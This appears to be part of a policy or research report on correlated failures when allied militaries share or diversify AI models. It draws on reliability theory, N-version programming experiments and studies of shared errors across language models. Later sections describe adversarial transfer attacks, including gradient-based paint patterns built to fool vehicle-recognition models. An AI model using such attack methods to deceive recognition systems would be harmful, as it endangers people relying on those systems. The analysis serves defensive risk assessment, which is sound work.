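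Suppose each of the five allies is wrong in 5% of cases, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The shared cause then makes all five wrong together in 0.5% of cases. When it is absent, each ally still has a 4.5% chance of being wrong on its own, but all five make separate errors at once in only about 2 of every 10 million cases, which adds almost nothing to the total. All five are right only when the shared cause is absent and no ally makes an error of its own. This happens in 79% of cases, so at least one ally is wrong in the other 21%.

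| Outcome | Independent errors | A tenth of failures shared | Identical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five wrong | About 3 in 10 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| At least three wrong | 0.12% | 0.58% | 5% |
| At least one wrong | 22.6% | 21.0% | 5% |

Even a small shared fraction makes a coalition-wide failure (first row) about 16,000 times as likely as it would be if the allies' errors were independent, while the chance that at least one ally is wrong hardly changes. The average number of allies in error is about 0.25 per case in every column. Sharing a system of the same quality therefore makes the allies' errors coincide more often without increasing the total number of errors.

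Nobody has a reliable estimate of beta for allied AI. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites sparse hardware data in which beta ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. With those values, all five allies would be wrong together in 0.35% to 2% of cases. The paper also gives an example of a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only 0.5% of the time with a realistic allowance for shared causes.

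Littlewood doubts that beta stays the same as components improve. Suppose the five allies cut their error rates from 5% to 2% by fixing only the mistakes unique to each army's model. Every army would see its own model improve, but all five would still fail together in 0.5% of cases, so beta would rise from 0.1 to 0.25.

The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause affects everyone in the group. If two allies adapt one base model and three adapt another, a flaw in the first base model affects only two of the five armies. Analysts therefore have to decide which systems belong in the same group. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for similarities such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and warns that uncertainty in this kind of analysis can lead to overestimates of shared failure. Treating all Maven users as one group could also overestimate it, since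 they may run different models inside Maven.

### Where variety helps and where it hurts

Using different AI systems protects a coalition when only one ally's system needs to work. For example, if five allies' radars watch the same stretch of sky for cruise missiles, and any ally that detects one warns the others, a missile arrives without warning only if all five systems miss it. If each system misses 5% of missiles, all five will miss one missile in 20 with identical software, one in 200 if a tenth of the failures are shared, and about one in three million if the failures are independent. A slightly better shared model would not make up for losing that protection.

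Using different models increases the risk of disaster when one ally's error is enough to cause it. For example, an airliner might cross five sectors, each guarded by a different ally's air-defence battery whose crew may fire on its own authority. A single battery that mislabels the airliner as a bomber could kill everyone on board. If the allies use five independent models, each wrong 5% of the time, at least one mislabels the airliner on 22.6% of flights. If they share one model, this falls to 5%, as long as every battery gets much the same view of the aircraft. Real error rates would have to be far lower, but as they fall, the risk with independent models approaches five times the risk with a shared one.

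The coalition can change the outcome by changing how many allies must agree before anyone fires. If all five had to agree, allies using independent models would almost never shoot down an airliner. But a single ally that failed to recognise a real bomber could stop the other four from shooting at it. A majority rule avoids both extremes, but it takes time and requires working communications. A coalition could sensibly use different models for missile warning and a common one for identifying friendly aircraft.

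### Why separately built systems still fail together

The first column of the table assumes that five separately built models have independent errors. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why this is almost never true, even if the developers share nothing. The paper studies programs that different teams write for the same task.

An input's difficulty is the share of all the programs teams might write that would get it wrong. If two teams work separately, their chances of failing on any one input are independent, so the chance that both fail on it is its difficulty squared. The joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of the squared difficulties, which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if the two programs' failures were independent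 across all inputs, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independent coins would both land tails 25% of the time. These coins do so 26% of the time because, although neither affects the other, both are always tossed under the same condition.

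The effect can be much larger with vehicles. Suppose 90% of pictures are easy, and each model gets 1% of them wrong. The other 10% show vehicles under netting or half hidden by trees, and each model gets 41% of those wrong. Each model's overall error rate is then 5%. Two models built in isolation would both be wrong on about 1.7% of pictures, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. When one model is wrong, there is an 82% chance that the picture was a hard one, so the other model is more likely than usual to be wrong too.

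All five models would be wrong together in about 0.12% of cases, thousands of times as often as if their errors were independent. But under a beta-factor model with about the same correlation between each pair, the figure would be near 1.5%. Measuring the correlation between pairs is therefore not enough to determine how often a whole coalition fails, because the same correlation can come from a few extremely hard inputs or from many moderately hard ones.

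Hard inputs also weaken majority voting. With independent errors, three or more of the five models would be wrong in 0.12% of cases. With the netting and the trees, that figure would be 3.3%, not much better than a single model. Eckhardt and Lee found that adding versions makes a majority vote worse on inputs that more than half of all versions get wrong. In another of their examples, voting among five versions reduced failures about 100-fold, whereas independent errors would have meant a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. They had to assume how difficulty was distributed, because they had almost no data on it.

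The theory was written for hand-coded programs, but it also applies well to recognition models because it only requires that some pictures be harder than others. It assumes that the teams have nothing in common. Allied developers may use the same training data or start from the same base model, in which case the theory would underestimate the chance that their systems fail together.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that engineers must measure how often systems fail together rather than assume that they fail independently. Measuring very rare failures takes a lot of testing. To be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs about 4,600 cases without a failure. To be equally confident that five allies fail together no more than three times in 10 million, the tester would need about 15 million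 cases without a five-way failure, and those cases would have to be representative of the war the allies would actually fight.

### Building systems to differ

Developers can lower the chance of joint failure by making the systems differ on purpose. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The joint failure rate is the product of the two average error rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the two systems can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

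Suppose one ally recognises vehicles from ordinary photographs and another from radar images. In a tenth of cases, fog raises the photographic model's error rate to 41%, while the radar model's is only 1%. In another tenth, metal debris raises the radar model's error rate to 41% and doesn't affect the photographic model. Both have a 1% error rate in all other cases. Each model still has an overall error rate of 5%, but both are wrong at once in only 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The correlation is about −0.03. The lowest possible correlation at these error rates is about −0.05, which would mean the two models never failed together.

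Engineers can't count on finding such a pair. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment in which the researchers had planted errors, according to Littlewood and colleagues, who call the case contrived. They see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. Different sensors don't guarantee one either, since the developers of both systems may find the same situations hard. For example, the camera can't detect a tank hidden in a barn, and the radar may miss it too.

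Failures are usually less correlated when systems are built with different methods, even if the correlation is still positive. If all methods are equally good and one working system is enough, a group of systems is safest when the methods are spread as evenly as possible. Five allies with three models would therefore be safest splitting them two, two and one, rather than three, one and one. If the methods aren't equally good, two very different systems can fail together more often than two built with the better method. Littlewood and colleagues note that when two of three systems must be right, deliberately using different methods can make the result worse, even if every system is equally reliable.

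### When an enemy chooses the input

All of these formulas assume that inputs arrive at random, in the same proportions as in testing, which may be true in a storm but won't be true against an enemy. In the example with easy and hard pictures, an enemy who always uses netting raises each model's error rate from 5% to 41%. The chance that two separately built models are both wrong rises from 1.7% to about 17%, although neither model has changed.

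An enemy who can test the models can do much better than that. Littlewood and colleagues explain that two known programs either both fail on a given input or they don't, so the probability of joint failure comes entirely from not knowing which input will arrive next. An enemy with copies of the models can remove that uncertainty by testing paint patterns in advance, which makes a 5% error rate on ordinary vehicles almost useless for predicting how the models will perform on the day of the attack.

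The risk then depends on whether any pattern fools all the models and how long the enemy needs to find it. If the enemy tries patterns at random and each has a 5% chance of fooling any one model, it takes 20 tries on average to fool one model or five identical ones. If all five models share a tenth of their failures, finding a pattern that fools them all takes about 200 tries. With independent errors, it takes about 3.2 million.

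Those figures overstate the benefit of variety, because a skilled attacker doesn't search at random. Attackers can use a model's calculations to guide the search. Experiments have counted how many attempts it takes to break a pool of different models. The enemy also may not need a single pattern that fools every model. If each ally watches a different sector, the enemy can paint the tanks in each sector to fool that sector's model. Five separate searches would take about 100 random tries, five times as many as fooling one shared model. Variety makes hiding much harder only where several allies look at the same tank and compare their answers.

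If the enemy wants just one ally to make an error, such as attacking a refugee convoy and so splitting the coalition, Schneier's objection about the weakest component applies. Average error rates can't show which of these dangers is greater, because they leave out what the enemy wants and which models it has obtained.

### What the hiring debate adds

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a related question in hiring, where many firms may use the same algorithm to rank job applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even if the algorithm doesn't malfunction.

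In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The second firm to hire takes the person it ranks highest among those left. The result depends on two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, the second firm must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

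If a shared algorithm is exactly as accurate as two firms' own evaluators and one firm uses it, the other does better with its own evaluator, because an independent opinion adds information. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the second firm does equally well with either. That firm would still prefer its rival to use a private evaluator, since a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms together would therefore hire better people if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm has a reason to adopt it whatever the other does, although the total result is still worse than if neither did. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow every driver down.

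The loss is small in the worked examples. It is about 4% with three candidates and plausible assumptions, and in a case with three firms, each firm's average result drops only from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also identify a common model of ranking errors in which sharing makes no difference, and a case in which it helps.

The argument also applies to military tasks that work like hiring. Suppose two allies each have one drone and a list of places where the enemy may have hidden a missile launcher. Once the first ally searches a place, the second goes elsewhere. If they share an AI model's ranking, the second drone goes to that model's second choice, and the model may be mistaken. A separate ranking would add a new judgement about where to look. The argument doesn't apply when five armies are identifying the same tank, because one army's answer doesn't remove an option from the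 others.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend shared algorithms against a wider set of objections. The first is that an applicant rejected by one firm's algorithm will be rejected everywhere. They answer that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whichever algorithms the firms use, though sharing an algorithm may change which ten.

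This answer fails for a coalition because the number of allies that fail is not fixed. Anywhere from none to all five can mislabel the same tank. The average is fixed at 0.25 allies per case, but the danger depends on how often allies fail together. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument depends on a limited number of exclusive places. Their counterexample is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, though they expect juries to avoid this because viewers would lose interest in identical ceremonies. A defence ministry has no audience to discourage it from agreeing with its allies, and agreement may look like success.

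Another worry about sharing a hiring algorithm is that applicants can concentrate on gaming it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that when firms use different algorithms, an applicant can pick one firm and game its system instead. This reply assumes that an applicant needs only one job, so it applies to allied militaries only if an enemy needs just one ally to make a mistake.

They also expect competition to limit the damage. If every firm relies on one algorithm, a firm that finds new information can hire good people the others overlooked. They cite a result that when firms choose their ranking methods freely, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms achieve. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models, but leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture.

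Those limits offer little reassurance to a coalition, because they apply to a total in which one firm's good hire can make up for another's bad one. Five armies that miss the same attack can lose a war they would have survived if they had made those mistakes on different days. Armies also face only weak market pressure to choose different models. A firm soon profits from hiring people its rivals overlooked, but an army that pays for an unusual model may see no benefit until a war begins, and much of the benefit then goes to its allies.

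Their suggestion of combining many algorithms into a single shared one is more promising. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that giving every firm the average of all the firms' estimates produced the best hires. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. If five allies' systems each erred independently in 5% of cases and all five allies followed the majority, they would be wrong in 0.12% of cases. That would be far better for the airliner than five separate decisions, though worse for missile warning than acting on any single alarm. But the simulations assume independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible. With the hard pictures described above, the majority is wrong in 3.3% of cases. The allies would also depend on one combined answer, and on being able to exchange data to produce it.

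The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop people from discovering its mistakes. They prove that in a simple model where everyone picks whatever looks best so far, separate groups eventually become more likely to identify the better option than one group that pools its information. In hiring, firms can't all take the top candidate, so some have to try people lower on the list. But allies can all ignore the same places. If a shared model wrongly labels a forest road as unused, all five may send their drones elsewhere, and nobody collects the pictures that would correct the label. Hedden and Raghavan note that this problem can be avoided if some people don't follow the recommendations. A coalition with one shared model could regularly send a few drones to places the model labels as unused.

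## Experiments on whether separately built systems make the same mistakes

Theory predicts that systems built by separate teams will fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Since the 1980s researchers have measured how often this happens, first with human-written programs and more recently with AI models. Most found far more joint failures than independent errors would produce. Combining different systems still usually helped, but much less than it would have if the errors had been independent.

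### Twenty-seven programs for missile defence

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote the same program, which had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

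Most of the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when only about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently.

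About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and many of these shared mistakes concerned geometry. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

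Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong, and only one of those outputs was the launch decision. A joint failure therefore did not always mean that two programs would have launched, or held back, by mistake. They also limited their conclusion to this one problem.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose running several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs, criticized the experiment for years, as did three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had followed a "casual programming process" and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

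In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The published UCLA papers did not report how often the programs failed together. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

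A NASA experiment provides better evidence than either side's arguments. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the resulting paper by Eckhardt and colleagues, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, as Knight and Leveson report.

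Voting still made the programs more reliable. Groups of three from the original 27 failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. A calculation from the published failure counts puts the rate for groups of three at about one in a million if the programs had failed independently. Voting therefore made failures about 18 times rarer, while a planner who assumed independence would have expected them to be several hundred times rarer.

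Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately built programs fail independently at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. An ally therefore can't show that its system will fail independently of its partners' systems by promising that its developers worked separately.

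### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment forty years later with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models through five coding tools and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million runs.

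Two or more of the remaining 21 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. The main bug was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

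When the programs voted in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with AI programmers. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of any group could outvote. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, about 416 times each on average, because two or more of their members shared a mistake. A coalition whose systems voted would similarly be well protected against one ally's poor system but not against a mistake that most of its systems make.

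Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect the shared specification of causing common mistakes, but that no known published study tests this. If the suspicion is right, allies that build separate systems from one joint requirement could introduce a shared weakness before choosing suppliers.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which 12 language models wrote programs for 224 short problems. Voting among three programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27%. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the wording of the prompt hardly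 helped.

Two other results are less encouraging for allies who hope to have their systems vote on answers. The models' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, where a second opinion would be most useful. No combination beat the best single model, which was right about 98% of the time, while the best pairing reached 97%. Many of the 12 models were small or old, so stronger ones might do better, but the ally with the best system could still lose accuracy by voting with the others.

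### Useful and useless disagreement

Researchers who build ensembles, which combine several models' outputs into one answer, have long tried to work out how much disagreement is worth. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) gave an exact answer for models that estimate a quantity and an ensemble that averages them:

ensemble's squared error = members' average squared error − members' average squared distance from the ensemble's estimate

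It follows from writing each member's error as the ensemble's error plus the difference between the member's estimate and the ensemble's, then squaring the sum. The cross terms cancel when averaged across members because the members' differences from their average add up to zero.

Suppose an enemy column is 10 km away, and two allies' models estimate the distance at 8 km and 13 km. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, an average of 6.5. An ensemble that averages the two estimates gets 10.5 km. Each model's estimate is 2.5 km from that, so the squared distance is 6.25, and the ensemble's squared error is 6.5 minus 6.25, or 0.25. If the models had estimated 12 km and 13 km, each would have been as accurate as before, but the ensemble's estimate would have been 12.5 km and its squared error 6.25. The ensemble does better with the first pair because their errors are in opposite directions and partly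 cancel.

No equally simple rule holds when models vote on a label, such as "tank" or "lorry". Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten ways of measuring diversity among such models and found them poor guides to the accuracy of the combined vote. An invented example shows why. If three models each mislabel 30 of the same 100 pictures, their mistakes can still overlap in different ways.

| How the mistakes overlap | Correlation between any two models | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
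|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two models share each mistake | 0.29 | 45 pictures | None |
| Half of each model's mistakes are its own, and all three share the rest | 0.29 | 15 pictures | 15 pictures |
| Errors are independent | 0 | About 22 pictures | About 3 pictures |
| The models are identical | 1 | 30 pictures | 30 pictures |

The first two rows have the same error rates and the same correlation, yet the majority is wrong three times as often in the first. It does even worse than three identical models, because just enough models share each mistake to form a majority. In the second row the vote works well, but no ally raises the alarm on the 15 pictures that every model gets wrong. To find out whether its allies' models are different enough, a coalition therefore has to measure failures under the rule it will use, whether a majority vote or a warning from any one ally.

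### Shared errors between language models

In the largest comparison of language models, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Chen (2026) reports in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the errors were substantially correlated, more so between accurate models and between models from the same provider. Gorbett and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that errors were correlated, and that the correlation increased with capability.

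This is a problem for allies who each plan to buy the best model available. Each new model may make fewer mistakes, but all the allies will have a larger share of those mistakes in common. Littlewood raised this doubt about the beta-factor model.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much pairing models from different families reduces shared mistakes. They gave true and false statements to 15 models from five families and recorded how often two models both accepted a false one. They used the models' text answers and probes, simple classifiers that classify a statement as true or false from the model's internal activity while it processes the statement.

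With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint failure rate, the share of false statements that both models accepted, fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint failure rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors in the joint-failure formula, and the rest followed from how often each model was wrong. Joint failure rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and a buyer who checked only whether two models came from different families would miss most of that variation.

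Counting shared errors normally requires test cases with known answers, which an army may not have for an enemy's new equipment. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial check that doesn't need known answers. They give each model two opposite statements, exactly one of which is true. For a drone picture, these could be "there are more than ten vehicles" and "there are ten or fewer vehicles". If two models both accept both statements, they have accepted the same false statement, even if no one knows which one it is. The models therefore fail together at least as often as this happens.

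The check misses consistent mistakes, because two models that both reject the true statement and accept the false one look the same as two models that are right. In the tests on text answers, it caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It would probably miss the paint pattern, since two models misled by it would both label the vehicle a lorry and reject the statement that it was a tank. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among the statements that two models accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of statement and only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

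Chen tested how often a whole group of models fails together by giving 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a universal failure. Even so, the result fits the invented example above, in which the correlation between pairs did not determine how often all the models were wrong.

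If every ally's model is wrong, voting among them can't produce the right answer. If only some are wrong, someone still has to work out which are right. In a separate test of 15 models on a mix of questions, the best single model was right 92.3% of the time. Always choosing the right model for each question would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question, and they achieved almost none of that gain. One used a language model with descriptions of all 15 models, and it picked the same top model every time. A headquarters officer who receives conflicting allied reports may likewise have little indication of which one is correct.

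Consistent answers from a single model can mislead too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the recorded cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is now old, and newer models would get more of the questions right. An exploratory check also found that GPT models and two smaller versions of Anthropic's Claude chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. A staff officer could therefore get the same wrong answer from repeated queries to one model, then get it again from an ally who uses another company's model.

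### Errors in the same direction

Allied staffs may also use models to predict what an adversary will do next. If all their models exaggerate the threat, the coalition could escalate a crisis that one cautious ally might have slowed down.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they act as one oracle with some noise. This figure is not comparable to the 0.26 from Gorbett and colleagues, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. If half of all events happen, and two forecasters independently choose probabilities at random, typically about 25 percentage points from 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 0.8.

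Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that the models err in the same direction. If they overestimated the chance of an enemy attack in the same way, three allies each using a different company's model would all be too alarmed. The questions came from a public forecasting site and covered topics from technology to health, so the models' bias could be different in a military crisis.

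In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used a market simulation to test models' actions as well as their forecasts. They asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 situations, then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain. The remaining trading was correlated between models, and the correlation was stronger for more capable pairs. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference, but the comparison used only 21 pairs made from seven models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

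Ross and colleagues then ran whole markets. Adding AI traders brought prices closer to the true value as long as the commentary they received was neutral. In another version, every AI trader received the same false commentary, which claimed that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than the displayed estimate. In markets with only AI traders, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The false commentary led traders to sell when the price was already too low.

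This happened with each of three models, two from Anthropic and one from Google. No market mixed the models, so the experiment does not show whether different models would have corrected each other. But all three did badly when they received the same false story. If allies share intelligence and one false report reaches every headquarters, running a different model in each may not stop them all from acting on it. The comparison with a crisis is loose, because traders in the simulation had a numerical estimate of the truth and only had to decide how much to buy or sell. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the effect appears outside markets.

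### Patterns that come from the test

Some apparent agreement between models comes from how researchers ask the questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Such a group could mean that several models lack the same knowledge. To check, Ali reordered the answer options so that the correct one appeared under each letter in turn.

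Apart from the models' overall skill, the strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer, not the content of the questions. It depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies and so seemed to know the answers to a group of questions whose correct answer was "A". Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions. This left only a faint pattern, which came mostly from near-duplicate models such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

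Ali also tested single models repeatedly. Answers generated separately showed no detectable pattern, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the sampling process) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Allies who copy each other's prompts might therefore add shared errors that don't come from the models. An army could reduce these errors by changing its prompts, without buying anything.

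These results are a good reason to distrust some claims about shared gaps in knowledge, but they do not show that models fail independently. Ali's method adjusts for differences in question difficulty before looking for further patterns, so its results do not count against Eckhardt and Lee's explanation for joint failures. The method could also miss real patterns. In simulations with a second broad skill half as strong as the first, it detected the second skill only about a fifth of the time.

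Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures as well as exaggerate them. A model that knows nothing gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so 67 models guessing independently would all miss a given question only about four times in a billion. Chen asked graduate-level multiple-choice science questions again without the options, and all the models failed the same 12.7% of them.

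Military software does both free-form and multiple-choice tasks. A language model that summarises an intercepted message writes freely, so a multiple-choice test may understate how often all the allies' models get the same message wrong. A recognition model usually picks from a fixed list of vehicle types, which is closer to multiple choice. If several such models tend to answer "lorry" whenever a picture is unclear, they will share mistakes because of a bias much like Llama-3.2-1B's towards "A".

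### What a different supplier buys

Variety gave some benefit in every experiment that compared similar models with different ones, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the measure. The table's rows for Gorbett and colleagues use the probe that showed the larger benefit.

| Experiment | Measure | Same model or family | Different models or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the possible gain from voting in threes | 27% | 44% |
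| Gorbett and colleagues | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Both models accept a false statement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Chen, mixed questions | Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard questions | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.38 |

If two allies run the same model and it is wrong in 5% of cases, both are wrong in 5% of cases. If they instead run two different models from one family, each with that error rate, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both are wrong in about 2.0% of cases. With models from different families and a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong in about 1.5%. Most of the reduction comes from running two different models, and using different families adds a smaller amount. The allies could get the same extra reduction by staying with one family and cutting each model's error rate from 5% to 4%.

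These figures use correlations from language tests, so they only illustrate the trade-off. They still suggest that a ministry should not accept a much worse model just because it comes from another company, and that two models from one company may be worth having if they really are different. Using different suppliers also protects against problems unrelated to shared errors, such as a company going bankrupt or withdrawing its product.

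The way two models write may be a better guide than their suppliers' names to whether they make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed the answers with ordinary file-compression software, both separately and in pairs. The more two models' answers shrink when compressed together rather than separately, the more structure they share. After adjusting for answer length and the characters used, Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose answers shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions.

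The relationship was modest, but it held on all ten sets. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for this kind of difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method needs only the models' outputs, so a ministry could use it on products whose makers won't reveal what is inside them. It has been tried only on language models and would need adapting to compare models that label images.

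### From exam questions to sensors and targets

None of these experiments tested recognition models on real military sensors. Knight and Leveson used simulated radar points and short programs, and the later studies used code, text or numbers. Together, the experiments give good reason to expect shared errors in allied systems, but they are not enough to estimate how common those errors would be.

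The test models all received identical inputs, whereas allies watching the same tank would have different views of it. Even two copies of one model might then disagree, so the tests could overstate how often allies fail together. The tests could also understate it, because they don't include conditions like fog over a whole sector, which makes nearly all of every ally's images harder to interpret at the same time.

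Error rates also differ. Researchers choose hard questions so that models make enough mistakes to study, whereas an army would want a targeting system that is rarely wrong. When errors are rare, even a modest correlation greatly increases how often systems fail together. If two systems are each wrong once in a thousand cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, they fail together about 260 times as often as independent systems would. The Virginia and California programs that failed together 325 times had a correlation of only about 0.22. A correlation measured on exam questions may not hold for a much more accurate system.

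Most tests also treat every wrong answer as equally bad. In targeting, one ally's model might classify a school bus as a tank while another classifies it as an ambulance. Both are wrong, but the disagreement might prevent an attack that matching errors would have encouraged. Measurements of how often two models give the same wrong answer, such as those by Kim and colleagues, reflect this danger better than counts of how often both are wrong, but they still don't measure how people and weapons systems act on the answer.

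## Experiments on one attack against many models

Models that share accidental mistakes may also share mistakes that an enemy can cause on purpose. In a transfer attack, an enemy builds an input to fool one model and then uses it against others. In experiments, these attacks work well between models adapted from the same base model and much less reliably between unrelated ones. Printed patterns designed to fool a model also tend to work less well when a real camera photographs them from above. But an enemy with copies of several dissimilar models can build patterns that fool models it has never tested.

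### Why an attack can transfer

Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2014 that attacks can transfer between neural networks, and Papernot and colleagues used this in 2016 to attack models they could not inspect. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) credits Demontis and colleagues with the first theoretical analysis of transfer, published in 2019.

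Suppose an attacker has a copy of a vehicle-recognition model and a picture of a tank. For each pixel, the attacker can calculate how a small change in brightness would alter the model's confidence that the picture shows a tank. Together these numbers make up the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the picture so that confidence drops fastest. A second model has a gradient of its own. For small changes, the effect of the altered picture on the second model is roughly:

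drop in confidence = size of the change × steepness of the second model's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients

If the cosine is 1, the attack works as well as one built on the second model itself. At 0.5 it is half as effective, and at 0 it does nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, use this cosine to measure how similar two vehicle detectors are. They also note that networks with different designs often pick out much the same features when they do the same task, so separately built models can have similar gradients. The formula assumes a small change to the input, and a new coat of paint is a large one, so the formula explains the mechanism but can't predict how well a pattern will transfer.

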